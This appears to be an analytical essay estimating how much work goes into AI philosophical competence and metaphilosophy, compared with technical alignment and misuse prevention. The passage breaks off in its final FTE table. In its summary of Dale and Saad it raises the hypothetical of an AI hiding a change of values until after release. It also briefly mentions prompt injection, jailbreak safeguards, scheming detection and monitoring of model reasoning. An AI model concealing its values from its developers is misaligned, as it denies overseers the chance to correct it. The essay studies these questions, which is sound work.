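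Tillman expects compute extrapolation to go furthest on tasks where incremental progress is easy to recognise, such as mathematics and cyber operations. In philosophy, such progress is clearly hard to recognise. A model that works on a proof for a week can check each lemma as it goes, but after a week on population ethics it may be unable to tell whether its fortieth draft is better than its tenth. If he is right, extra computing power would widen the gap between mathematical and philosophical ability, at least at first. He also thinks compute extrapolation will probably spread to new fields as AI systems learn to notice subtle differences in quality.

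### AI character

The largest new topic of 2026 is AI character, meaning the values and habits that developers give their systems. MacAskill and Davidson published *The importance of AI character* on 23 March and *AI should (sometimes) be proactively prosocial* six days later, according to MacAskill's Forethought page. *What should go in a model spec?* followed in June. A model spec is a developer's document setting out how its models should behave.

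The argument that AI character matters rests on scale. According to the introduction to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview, hundreds of millions of people already consult AI about therapy, politics and how to treat others. As AI takes over more of the economy, its character could become the personality of most of the world's workforce. A small flaw in the moral outlook of one widely used model would then push an enormous number of decisions in the same direction, whereas human advisers' moral mistakes differ from person to person.

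MacAskill places the interesting debate between the extremes of an AI that simply does what its user asks and one that has goals entirely of its own and helps when it is paid or happens to want to. In its plans for 2026, Forethought listed questions about how AI systems should respond to requests that would help someone seize power, how they should approach ethical reasoning, and whether instructions or virtues should guide them more. It had already advised some companies on their model specs, so this work can influence practice fairly directly.

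This research is closely related to AI philosophical competence but not quite about it. A model spec can require an assistant to raise moral doubts with its user, and perhaps specify how strongly to press them, but it cannot by itself make those doubts well founded. Yet a competent moral reasoner would be of little use to the engineer if its spec forbade it to question instructions. How an AI should approach ethical reasoning belongs to both subjects, and a detailed answer would fall within the narrow count.

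### The AI Philosophy Competition

Forethought's clearest contribution to the narrow count is funding a competition run by others. Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, two philosophers at the National University of Singapore, organised what they call the first AI Philosophy Competition. They wrote in Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest* that they aimed to gauge AI's philosophical capabilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community". Thornley and MacAskill had also written *Risk-Averse AIs*, which Forethought published in June 2026.

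Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to generate most of each essay, though the rules allowed some human guidance. Entrants also had to submit a methodology report explaining how they had produced each essay. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers planned to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Their first list of judges had twelve philosophers, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne, and they planned to add more.

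The best three essays win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 as they see fit among entrants with creative methodologies. The total of $11,000 is about 0.3% of Forethought's baseline budget for the year. Almost half of it rewards methods for getting good philosophy out of a model. That part could be more useful than the essay prizes, because other people can try a method on new questions and developers might learn from it.

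The results will show what AI can do at its best when a motivated person uses it. An entrant can generate a hundred essays and submit the best three, which requires the entrant to recognise good philosophy even if the model cannot. The methodology reports should help the judges see how much entrants selected in this way. But a winning essay won't show how often the same model reasons badly when an ordinary user asks it a moral question, and that frequency matters more for large-scale philosophical error.

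The judges also have to avoid rewarding persuasive writing over sound argument. Professional philosophers are better placed to do this than most readers, and because entrants chose their own topics, some essays will fall within a judge's speciality, but the judges have no answer key. The competition may well motivate people to work on the problem, as Dai hoped a benchmark would. But a benchmark would also need fixed questions and repeated trials to compare next year's models with this year's.

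### How neglected Forethought considers these questions

In his 2024 announcement, MacAskill judged the governance of explosive growth to be about as important as alignment, "not dramatically less tractable" and currently much more neglected. He concluded that extra effort would probably do more good there than in alignment. This follows from the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness. MacAskill gave no figures, but suppose two problems are equally important, and one is half as tractable but receives a twentieth of the resources. An extra dollar would then do ten times as much good on the more neglected problem.

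Forethought's *Donate* says that most work so far has gone into reducing the risk of misalignment, and that many other areas seem particularly neglected. It also points out that the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute and the Worldview Investigations team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which all worked on big-picture questions of this kind, no longer exist. However, Forethought had written in the comments on its launch post that the Worldview Investigations team had apparently merged into another research team, so some of that capacity may remain.

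Joe Carlsmith, a former member of the Worldview Investigations team who now works at Anthropic, calls Forethought's niche "both highly neglected and crucially important". Zach Freitas-Groff of Longview Philanthropy, an organisation that advises donors, also calls Forethought's central question neglected. Both opinions are informed, but they come from testimonials in a fundraising appeal.

These statements all concern something much broader than philosophical error. Forethought's main example of a neglected area outside alignment is AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Hardly anyone may have studied such coups before 2025, but that doesn't show how many people study AI's ability to do philosophy. The statements are better evidence about the middle count, because Forethought also argues that most work on the long-term future has aimed at avoiding existential catastrophe,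 and that achieving a near-best future might be even more important.

Not everyone at Forethought thinks that a neglected problem deserves more work. When a reader of the launch post asked about gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people slowly lose influence to AI without any takeover, one team member doubted the value of working on it. They thought that people would probably foresee and prevent the bad scenarios, especially with the help of advanced AI, and that the rest would be hard to influence. Another commenter objected that many people were not seeing the problem coming, and that foresight does not stop outcomes that competition forces on everyone. Dai could reply the same way to people who say that future AI will solve philosophical problems.

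### What share of its output counts

The EA Forum's page on Forethought lists 21 posts, made up of the launch announcement and 20 research pieces posted there between March and June 2026. The table categorises the research pieces based on their titles and what Forethought has published about its research topics. The strict version of the middle count includes only AI tools for human reasoning and strategy research on how a surviving civilisation might go wrong. The generous version adds AI character and MacAskill's essay *The Saturation View*.

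| Pieces | Number | Narrow | Middle, strict | Middle, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Futures* essays | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| AI for epistemics and decision advice | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| *The value of moral diversity* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI character and model specs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| *The Saturation View* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Others, such as risk-averse AI, honesty towards AI systems and middle powers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
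| Total | 20 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

On this list, the middle count includes between 50% and 75% of Forethought's research, and the narrow count includes none of it. The 50% to 75% range is probably too high, because the six *Better Futures* essays are one series from 2025 that MacAskill reposted on a single day in April 2026. If they count as one piece, the range falls to between 33% and 67% (5 to 10 of 15 pieces). The list also omits most of the more than 20 papers from Forethought's first year. Of the five that Forethought presents as highlights, three belong in the middle count (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, *AI Tools for Existential Security* and *Better Futures*). The other two are on coups and on whether AI research could accelerate itself.

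The plans for 2026 suggest a lower figure. Of the five topics that Forethought expected to study, only the follow-up to *Better Futures* clearly qualifies, and including AI character would make two. The other three are coups, deals with AI systems and space governance. A November 2026 podcast episode about whether the United States could dominate access to space also falls outside both counts. About half seems a fair central estimate for the middle count, though anything from a fifth to three quarters is defensible.

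Adding the guest post *Can AI do philosophy?* and the interview with Dai, which are not on the forum's list, would bring the narrow count to 2 of 22 pieces, or 9%. That overstates the share, because it leaves out all the guest posts and podcast episodes on other subjects. A few per cent is more likely. All these shares count titles and ignore length, so they are a poor guide to how researchers spend their time.

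### Whether it is metaphilosophy

In the 2026 LessWrong thread about the word "metaphilosophy", the commenter who thought Forethought was more or less doing this work expected moral disagreement to persist. He thought that capturing 80–90% of the future's value through a mixture of philosophy and politics would be much easier than capturing all of it. People with different values could trade with one another or jointly pay for things they all regard as good, and he considered such arrangements effective insurance against getting philosophy wrong. He worried that Dai and others, unless they narrowed their scope, would use the lack of a solution to justify policies with large downsides, such as a pause in AI development.

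For someone who thinks this way, Forethought is working on the right things. MacAskill published an essay on moral public goods in February 2026, and one part of *Better Futures* is titled *Convergence and Compromise*.

The other commenter replied that narrowing the scope too early leads back to the strategies one wanted an alternative to. A list of sensible projects gives no protection if people's ways of judging their plans are badly wrong. Trade is similarly limited because it can only satisfy values that at least one party holds. If all the parties overlook the suffering of digital minds, none of them will ask for it to stop.

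Hardly any of Forethought's publications are about philosophical reasoning itself, so the second commenter is right about the classification under the definition used here. Forethought studies what could go wrong if people reason badly, and how institutions and tools might limit the damage. The first commenter may still be right about whether this work is a good substitute.

Forethought's own research would benefit from an answer to Dai's question. On Manifund, it lists research mistakes, such as missing a crucial consideration or choosing the wrong frame, among its most likely causes of failure, and says it relies on outside feedback and a critical internal culture to catch them. A commenter there asked what findings would convince Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. He pointed out that in its paper on whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, estimates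 of one key parameter for computer vision run from 0.8 to 2.4, on both sides of the threshold at which the model predicts such an acceleration. Better data could at least narrow that range, but no comparable measurement would show that *Better Futures* had overlooked something.

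## Who else works on AI and philosophical error?

Forethought mostly describes tools that could help people reason. The Future of Life Foundation and the Cosmos Institute pay people to build such tools. The others working on the problem are philosophers at AI companies, academics and a few individuals with small projects.

### AI tools for human reasoning

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. The foundation, which helps people start new organisations, offered each fellow a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 and shared office space in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows were to build pilot AI tools for "coordination and epistemics" and could present them at the end to possible funders, including the foundation. The foundation feared that leaders facing rapid, high-stakes change would be disoriented, misunderstand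 their situation or fail to coordinate, and so lead the world into catastrophe.

The cohort reportedly had 30 fellows, although the foundation gives no number in its announcement or in its job listing, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*. The listing describes the position as full-time, so 30 fellows working for 12 weeks would come to about 7 FTE over a year. Their stipends would total between $750,000 and $1.5 million.

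The fellowship belongs in the middle count, though only part of it is likely to be relevant to philosophical error. For example, a tool that helps two governments track their promises to each other would fit the announcement well, but it would not address a philosophical error such as an engineer's certainty that software cannot suffer.

The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that trains and funds technologists interested in philosophy, makes smaller and quicker grants. According to its *Cosmos Grants are back!*, a grantee in 2026 gets $1,000 to $10,000, occasionally more, and has 90 days to produce something. Applicants need no credentials. One track supports work that helps people practise their own judgement and avoid deferring too much to AI. That aim conflicts somewhat with the hope of leaving philosophical questions to future AI systems. Cosmos runs the other track, which supports "truth-seeking",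 with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation.

Cosmos Institute's *Fast grants* lists a $1 million pool for the truth-seeking track, part of it in computing credits. FIRE announced the same amount when the programme began, so this is probably one pool for several rounds, not an annual budget.

Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* lists the largest cohort so far, with 40 projects on autonomy, 33 on truth-seeking and 7 from a seminar at Oxford. At the usual rates, the 80 grants would cost between $80,000 and $800,000 in total. The upper figure would pay for only about two and a half people at Forethought.

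Many of the projects belong in the middle count, such as a benchmark that measures whether AI strengthens or degrades the way people form beliefs. Others fall outside all three counts, including a wearable device that helps elderly people remember social interactions. Going by their one-line descriptions, four come close to the narrow count:

- *Alienation of Will* tests how well AI agents distinguish decisions that involve values from merely operational ones, and whether they really track the difference or only imitate it.
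- *Moral Monocultures* tests whether panels of AI debaters contain any moral diversity.
- *PAUSE* is a chatbot that resists giving final verdicts on difficult questions.
- *Looks Like Montaigne* is a language model fine-tuned on self-questioning and deliberately inconclusive prose.

*Alienation of Will* is the most relevant to the engineer's case. Her assistant treated the agents' welfare as a detail of the training scheme, when it was a moral question that the whole scheme depended on. The project also addresses Dai's worry that a system might copy philosophers' evaluations without learning what those evaluations are based on, although a 90-day prototype is unlikely to settle that. The two projects that discourage firm conclusions could teach a model to sound undecided without making it any better at weighing arguments.

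Cosmos reports that earlier grants have led to companies and published papers. One of these papers explains why hidden text can hijack a language model, an attack called prompt injection. That is security research, so not all of Cosmos's spending belongs in the middle count. A reader of the 2026 announcement saw the projects as pieces of an "emerging epistemic infrastructure", but wondered where they would eventually connect.

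Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosophy graduate student, has had support from both organisations. He held a Future of Life Foundation fellowship, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026). His grant from Cosmos inspired him to co-found Sophron Research, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. His CV (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) lists a benchmark, built with two colleagues, for how language models influence their users' views, and an unfinished paper on epistemic virtues in evaluations of language models. The benchmark belongs in the middle count because it measures an effect on people. The paper could belong in the narrow count, since a model's own epistemic virtues, such as giving an unwelcome argument a fair hearing, are a large part of being good at philosophy. Forethought proposes tests of such virtues in *Design Sketches*.

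### Philosophers inside AI companies

When Dai complained in 2025 about the lack of philosophers in alignment, he could name only Amanda Askell. About a dozen philosophers at Anthropic and Google now appear in public lists and news reports. *Від безробітних до затребуваних*, a summary of a New York Times article in the Ukrainian magazine Фокус, reports at least six philosophers at each of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) and Daily Nous give some idea of what half of the dozen do.

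| Philosopher | Company | Reported work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda Askell | Anthropic | Behaviour of the Claude models | Observer |
| Joe Carlsmith | Anthropic | Claude's character | Observer |
| Harvey Lederman | Anthropic | Alignment and character | Daily Nous |
| Iason Gabriel | Google DeepMind | AI and morality | Observer |
| Henry Shevlin | Google DeepMind | Machine consciousness, relationships between humans and AI, readiness for AGI | Observer |
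| Geoff Keeling | Google | AI welfare | Comment on Daily Nous |

The other six are Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas at Google DeepMind. Lederman said he would continue to teach at New York University, so the twelve philosophers may amount to fewer than 12 FTE.

All twelve belong in the wide count. The reported work concerns how a model should behave, what its character should be and how people should treat it. None of it is described as making a model better at philosophy, for example by training it to notice when a word changes meaning halfway through an argument.

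However, job descriptions are weak evidence of what people do at work. Someone who shapes a model's character may well read many of its moral arguments and correct the bad ones, and that work would belong in the narrow count.

Some contractors do work of this kind. In a comment on the Daily Nous list, Samuel Elgin describes light consulting for AI firms that want their models to reason more rigorously. He presents a dilemma, usually a moral one, and asks the model what people ought to do and why. He then presses it on the weak points of its argument and writes a statement for the firm about what went well and badly. Another commenter, who signs as Elizabeth, says they do the same work and wonders whether it is for the same company.

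This is close to what Bentham's Bulldog proposes, because the philosopher evaluates the argument and not just the verdict. So companies already pay for some work in the narrow count, and counting only named employees will miss it. Two comments are too few to show how common this work is. It is also unclear how much it improves the models, since Elgin writes that the programming is completely beyond him.

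The number of philosophers at OpenAI is less clear. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports chief executive Sam Altman's claim that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed the rules for ChatGPT. Yet neither the Daily Nous list nor the comments below it name a philosopher who currently works there. Both could be accurate if most of the hundreds gave advice briefly and then went back to their universities. Counting them as staff would make the wide count many times larger, even though each may have done only a few hours' work.

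Some people suspect that companies hire philosophers for appearances. The Week reports accusations of "ethics-washing", and a commenter on Daily Nous worried that the hires might just make the companies' products easier to accept. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that the companies were hiring good people who probe the issues, not "PR types". He supervised Shevlin's doctorate, so he knows how good at least one of the hires is, but he isn't neutral.

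Even a company that sincerely wants philosophers may hire them for work that has little to do with philosophical error. Cycorp, which has spent decades trying to give a computer common sense, employed philosophers as "ontological engineers" long before language models existed. One of them, a specialist in ancient philosophy, recalls in a comment under the Daily Nous list that the company really cared about his ability to write statements and chains of reasoning in predicate logic, a formal language for describing objects and their relations.

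Companies and non-profits also employ philosophers to study whether AI systems can suffer, but the narrow count excludes this work. Anthropic has a model welfare team, and Eleos AI, a small non-profit led by the philosopher Robert Long, works only on model welfare. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Observer that a company might either repeat humanity's past moral errors or grant rights to AI systems too early and make them harder to control.

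### Academic philosophy

Academic philosophers of AI mostly write about particular questions, so their work usually belongs only in the wide count. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, come closer to philosophical error. They divide the alignment problem into a technical part, how to make AI systems act on the intended values, and a normative part, which values those should be. They write that the normative part has received relatively little attention.

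Dale and Saad examine what happens when an AI encounters an evolutionary debunking argument. The argument is that we have no justification for some of our values because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track moral truth. They compare this to learning that one's belief about where baobab trees grow came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but one no longer has a good reason to hold it. Philosophers have used such arguments against egoism, the desire for retribution and the preference for one's own species, and a few have used them against morality in general.

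Suppose a company has built an AI whose values it is happy with. The AI will probably meet debunking arguments sooner or later, and Dale and Saad see problems with every obvious way of preparing it:

- The company could keep the arguments from it. But a very capable system would probably find them online or work them out for itself. It might even infer from the concealment that the arguments are good ones.
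- The company could simply leave them out of training. The AI might then change its values after release, when mistakes do more damage.
- The company could train it to accept all such arguments, in which case someone could change its values with a baseless one.
- The company could train it to accept only the good ones. The AI might learn that it should give up speciesism because tribal instincts produced it, and then give up the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. It would also have a motive to hide a change of mind until after release, if admitting it would prevent the release.

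Only the last option could work for long, and it requires an AI that can tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones. The paper is therefore partly about AI philosophical competence, though it approaches it from alignment. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence over what the AI does. They acknowledge that debunking arguments are extremely controversial, but an unsound argument can still change a system's values. They predict stumbling blocks for future systems and do not measure them in existing ones.

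Dale and Saad's paper fits best in the middle count. They cite Dai among those who had already discussed philosophical problems as a source of misalignment, so at least a little of his work has reached academic philosophy.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) is more directly about how well AI systems reason. It argues that people now widely recognise the need for ethical constraints on what these systems produce, but have paid far less attention to constraints on how they form beliefs. Its example is source attribution bias, where a model rates the same argument as more or less credible depending on who is said to have made it. Earlier research had found this bias in AI systems, and the paper adds evidence that frontier models penalise some arguments because they are attributed to a partisan source.

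This kind of test is useful for philosophy because it doesn't need an answer key. If a model rates an argument about abortion as strong when it is attributed to one person and weak when it is attributed to another, at least one rating is wrong, whatever the truth about abortion. But the test can only catch inconsistency, so a model that rates every bad argument as strong, whoever makes it, would pass. Despite that limitation, the paper belongs in the narrow count.

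### The institutes that closed

Oxford University used to have two institutes where philosophers could study such questions full time. One was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom established in 2005. 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down* lists Elon Musk, the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute among the institute's funders. Its researchers helped start several fields, including AI alignment and the study of moral uncertainty, or what to do when one doesn't know which moral theory is right.

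Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy told the Future of Humanity Institute to stop hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it said it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* reports that the faculty did not make its reasons public. They could have been administrative, financial or intellectual. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times only that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research, and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. So the closure is not good evidence that anyone at Oxford thought the questions unimportant.

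The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. It gives no reason for closing in its short history of itself. It worked on philosophy, economics and psychology, and held 20 academic workshops. Its publication list, which includes papers by affiliates and outside contributors, has 22 philosophy papers under AI risk and digital minds. Judging by their titles, at least four are about building agents that allow people to shut them down, which is technical alignment. Most of the digital minds papers are about consciousness, welfare or how people should treat AI systems. Of the 22, only Dale and Saad's paper is clearly about how a philosophical argument should change an AI's values.

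Some of this capacity remained after the institute closed. Of the staff who wrote papers for it, Adam Bales is now at Google DeepMind, Patrick Butlin at Eleos AI, Elliott Thornley at the National University of Singapore and MacAskill at Forethought. The field has probably lost fewer people than the two closures suggest, but it has lost places where a philosopher could spend years on a question that no company or donor had asked about. A philosopher hired to improve a product may not have the same freedom.

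### Individuals and small projects

A few people work on questions in the narrow count without the backing of an institute. Seth Lazar examines AI competence in one branch of philosophy in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* He is a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University and the Australian National University, and a senior research fellow at Cosmos. He sometimes feels that he is pushing the frontiers of philosophy, but on bad days he worries that he has just become an amateur computer scientist. A junior philosopher who needs a permanent job may be less able to take that risk than an established professor.

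A doctoral student is working on something closer to metaphilosophy. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, the student describes trying to make reflective equilibrium usable in conversations between humans and AI. Reflective equilibrium is a method in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. For example, someone who thinks only living organisms matter, but is disturbed by the idea of torturing a digital copy of her brother, would have to revise either her principle or her judgement about the copy.

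The student hopes the method can bridge disagreements between people, and between a person's past and future selves. A precise version might help an AI tell whether it has helped a user reach a view she can stand by or merely talked her into one. However, a person's principles and judgements can fit together perfectly and still be wrong, as a slave-owner's might have been.

The label "AI philosophy" can also mislead someone looking for such work. FIG's *AI philosophy* describes projects that fellows can work on with more senior researchers. Many of the topics are in decision theory or technical alignment, such as how to detect scheming and whether developers could keep agents under control by training them to be impatient. These too fall outside the narrow count, though some are relevant to Dai's concerns. One project, on how to distinguish threats from offers, could help with commitment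 races. Another is on whether corrigibility is a better target than full alignment, which matters to anyone who hopes that obedient AI and conscientious users will be enough. Fellows on that project aim first for a blog post.

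## How many people work on it, compared with technical alignment and misuse prevention?

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 FTEs were working on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from his estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. He sorted more than 110 organisations into categories such as interpretability, evaluations and governance, but had no category for metaphilosophy or AI philosophical competence. His figures are therefore mainly useful for measuring neighbouring fields. The size of the effort on philosophical error has to be estimated from yearly lists of safety agendas, Toby Ord's guess at the number of philosophers interested in AI safety, and the known staff of groups such as Forethought.

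### How McAleese counted

McAleese searched for organisations that work on AI safety, then looked at each one's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its research output. He calls the final figure for each organisation "an intuitive guess based on this information".

McAleese's printed tables do not match the totals in his text. For technical work, the text gives 629 FTEs, 604 of them at organisations still active in 2025. The table's rows also add up to 629, but its bottom line has 645, apparently because he did not update it after removing a duplicate entry. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table has 45 and 489. The FTE gaps are only 2–3%, much smaller than the uncertainty in his guesses.

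Several commenters thought the figures for the large AI companies were too low. The technical table lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one commenter believed Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had tried to count teams working full time on technical safety, and that he might be underestimating companies that had grown so fast. He also acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time, and his method leaves them out. The university figures have the same problem. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at 18 FTEs, while the table lists 10. Some other figures are too high. McAleese lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTEs, but one of its employees thought perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically about governing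 very advanced AI.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and inferred that the current figure of 600 technical FTEs might be too low by 50–100%, which would put the true number at 900 to 1,200. But part of the upward revision comes from the new model's assumption that every organisation has always had its present size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. The figure of 600 is still more likely to be too low than too high, though probably not for the commenter's reason.

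McAleese's fitted curves have technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. Given the 2025 totals, those rates imply about 340 technical FTEs in 2022, close to his original estimate of 300, and about 230 non-technical FTEs, more than twice his original 100. Much of the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work therefore probably comes from a more complete list. If technical staff kept growing at that rate after 2025, there would be about 730 FTEs by autumn 2026, but the difference between that and the 2025 figure of 600 matters little for this comparison.

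Even 600 people is not many for a technical problem of this kind. In the comments, McAleese gave comparisons he had produced with ChatGPT, including roughly 3,000 researchers on the Human Genome Project. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. On that view, technical alignment is understaffed too, even though it has a hundred times as many people as metaphilosophy.

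Four organisations in the tables do work that could belong in the middle count. McAleese lists Forethought at 8 FTEs and the Cosmos Institute at 5 FTEs. Formation Research, with 2 FTEs, studies the risk of lock-in. The AI Objectives Institute, with 16 FTEs, works partly on using AI to improve how people deliberate and act together. The tables also include two researchers who work under their own names, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, at 1 FTE each, but they don't include Dai.

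### One line in 2023

Counting people by organisation tends to miss subjects that people study alone or part-time. The "shallow reviews", yearly lists of active research agendas in technical AI safety, are better suited to finding such subjects because they classify work by its aim. They also estimate how many people pursue each agenda.

The bar for inclusion in 2023 was very low, requiring only that the compilers had heard of an agenda and that at least one person had been working on it recently. Metaphilosophy still did not make the main list. It appears under the heading "Meta, mysteries, more" in *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion post for material cut to keep the list readable. The entry consists only of the word "metaphilosophy", the year, Dai's name and the estimate "probably <1 FTE".

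This is the most direct estimate of the narrow count in any of the lists, but it is a guess about one person. It supports Dai's complaint of the same year that virtually nobody else was interested. The compilers warned that their main list probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. They also did not look for academics who do not describe their work as alignment, so they could easily have missed a philosopher writing about how to judge an AI's moral arguments.

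For comparison, the 2023 list puts about 80 FTEs, with a question mark, on ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact computations inside a trained model. The appendices include two topics related to metaphilosophy. One is decision theory, where Ben Levinstein, now at Anthropic, is listed. The other is a machine ethics project at the Center for AI Safety, which aimed to have AI systems represent what is good in itself as well as what users want for a given task, partly to avoid value lock-in. The compilers did not know whether anyone was still working on that project.

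### No line in 2024 or 2025

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has no entry for metaphilosophy. The review started from the previous year's list and has separate sections for agendas that had produced nothing public and for those known to be inactive. Metaphilosophy is in neither, so it seems to have dropped out without anyone deciding that it was inactive.

The 2024 review probably omits the subject because it excludes "illegible or exploratory research – anything which doesn't have a manifesto". Dai published his own account of illegible problems the following year, so the shared word is a coincidence, but in both senses illegible work can be overlooked. Will Aldred had complained in January 2024 that the subject lacked a research agenda, and without one it could not qualify for a list of agendas. Its small size would not have disqualified it, because the review has an entry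 with half an FTE, on formalising the boundaries between an agent and its environment.

A search of the 2024 review for "philosophy" finds several agendas, but the result is misleading because the compilers label some work "maths/philosophy" when its role is to provide concepts for other approaches. One such agenda, on the formal conditions under which an agent would accept being shut down, is technical alignment. The entry closest to Dai's concern is a stub on alternatives to utility theory (the usual formal model of rational choice). It refers readers to Chris Leong's work on a "Wisdom Explosion" and gives no staff estimate.

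The compilers searched more thoroughly for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). They spent about two hours on each entry, twice as long as the year before, and processed all posts on the Alignment Forum as well as every alignment paper on the main preprint server. Their table has more than 70 agendas. None of them is about metaphilosophy or about making AI good at philosophy, but three come fairly close:

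- Agent foundations tries to provide "philosophical clarity" and mathematical definitions for concepts such as agency. There is no staff estimate.
- Work on model specs and constitutions decides which values and rules a model should follow. The compilers name Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith and give no staff estimate.
- "Aligned to who?" looks for ways to respect the variety of human values when aligning AI, with 5 to 15 FTEs. Seth Lazar is one of the names.

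A researcher on any of these might improve an AI's philosophical judgement as a by-product. For example, someone who writes a constitution has to decide what the model should do when a user presents a clever argument for cruelty, and might find that the model needs to be better at spotting the flaw. The estimates don't show how often such improvements happen.

The missing entries are good evidence that no published research programme with several staff existed in this area by the end of 2025, because people who had looked for small agendas three years in a row would probably have found one. The evidence is weaker for individuals, since a search for alignment papers could miss work such as *Epistemic Constitutionalism*. The lists also cannot show what companies do in private.

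### Technical alignment and misuse in the same lists

Estimates for the large agendas vary widely with their definitions. The 2024 review lists more than 100 FTEs on interpretability, more than 100 on evaluations of what models can do, and more than 1,000 on "iterative alignment", which covers the teams at most AI companies that train a finished base model to be helpful and behave well. These teams alone outnumber everyone in McAleese's technical table. Much of their work fits the definition of technical alignment used here, although many safety researchers would call it ordinary product development.

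In 2025 the compilers estimated that 100 to 200 FTEs worked on reverse-engineering neural networks and 10 to 100 on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The estimates for all agendas add up to about 1,100 to 2,900, treating "100+" as 100. This total is inflated because the same researcher can appear under several headings, but it also leaves out iterative alignment, which has no estimate that year. McAleese's 600 is therefore a cautious figure for technical alignment. It even includes some misuse prevention, because many of the organisations he lists work on both.

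The agenda most relevant to misuse prevention is safeguards, which had more than 100 FTEs in 2025. According to the review's website, safeguards are layers of defence around a running model, such as classifiers and monitors that detect and block jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). If someone disguises a request for nerve-agent instructions as a chemistry exam, a classifier may still detect it and block the answer. Some of this work protects against the model's own misbehaviour rather than misuse by people.

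Misuse prevention also includes three smaller agendas. Between 10 and 50 FTEs test whether models have dangerous knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, and another 10 to 50 work on removing such knowledge from trained models. A further 10 to 100 work on making it harder to strip the safety features out of models that anyone can download. Together with safeguards, the total is 130 to 300 FTEs, and 200 is a reasonable round figure.

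This is probably an underestimate. The lists cover research, so they leave out investigators who close criminals' accounts and officials who work on weapons controls. Counting everyone whom companies describe as safety staff would give an overestimate. The 2024 review puts OpenAI's safety systems group at 80 people but adds that many of them were working on bad language and copyright. McAleese's tables would give a much lower number, since the five organisations in his "AI security" category have only 21 FTEs in total. Most misuse prevention happens inside AI companies and government institutes, which he lists under other headings.

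### Ord's fifty philosophers

In 2025, Ord estimated that "maybe 50" philosophers engage with effective altruism or AI safety. He gave MacAskill and Carlsmith as examples of people who had worked on several of the problems Dai listed for philosophers, and said he had occasionally worked on infinities in ethics and decision theory himself. He also thought some of the fifty had left philosophy to work on things such as AI alignment.

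Dai replied that, as far as he knew, none of the three was working on alignment full time or anywhere near it, and that the total effort was "clearly far from adequate". His reply shows why fifty people may not amount to 50 FTEs. If each spent a tenth of their time on relevant questions, they would amount to 5 FTEs, or 25 if each spent half. Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic, so the reply is out of date for him.

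However, time spent on alignment is the wrong test of who works on philosophical error. A philosopher who studies full time how a society could lock in a moral mistake belongs in the middle count but would not qualify as an alignment researcher. Ord's fifty are best understood as people who could do this work and already know why someone might want them to. The number also leaves out philosophers of AI with no connection to effective altruism or AI safety, who belong in the wide count.

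### Adding up the three counts

The next table shows one way to build the counts, in FTEs. Each row adds people or working time not included in the rows above. The low values include only fairly well documented work, with little time counted for part-time contributors. The high values are based on generous estimates of how much time people spend. Where nobody has reported hours, both values are guesses.

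| Who | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai | 0.5 | 1 | The 2023 estimate was "probably <1" |
| Doctoral student on reflective equilibrium | 0.5 | 1 | Half or all of their time |
| Forethought, narrow work | 0.4 | 1 | 3% or 8% of 13 staff |
| Lazar, *Epistemic Constitutionalism* and the AI Philosophy Competition | 0.5 | 2 | Part-time academic work |
| Four Cosmos projects | 0.1 | 1 | 90 days each, at a tenth of full time or full time |
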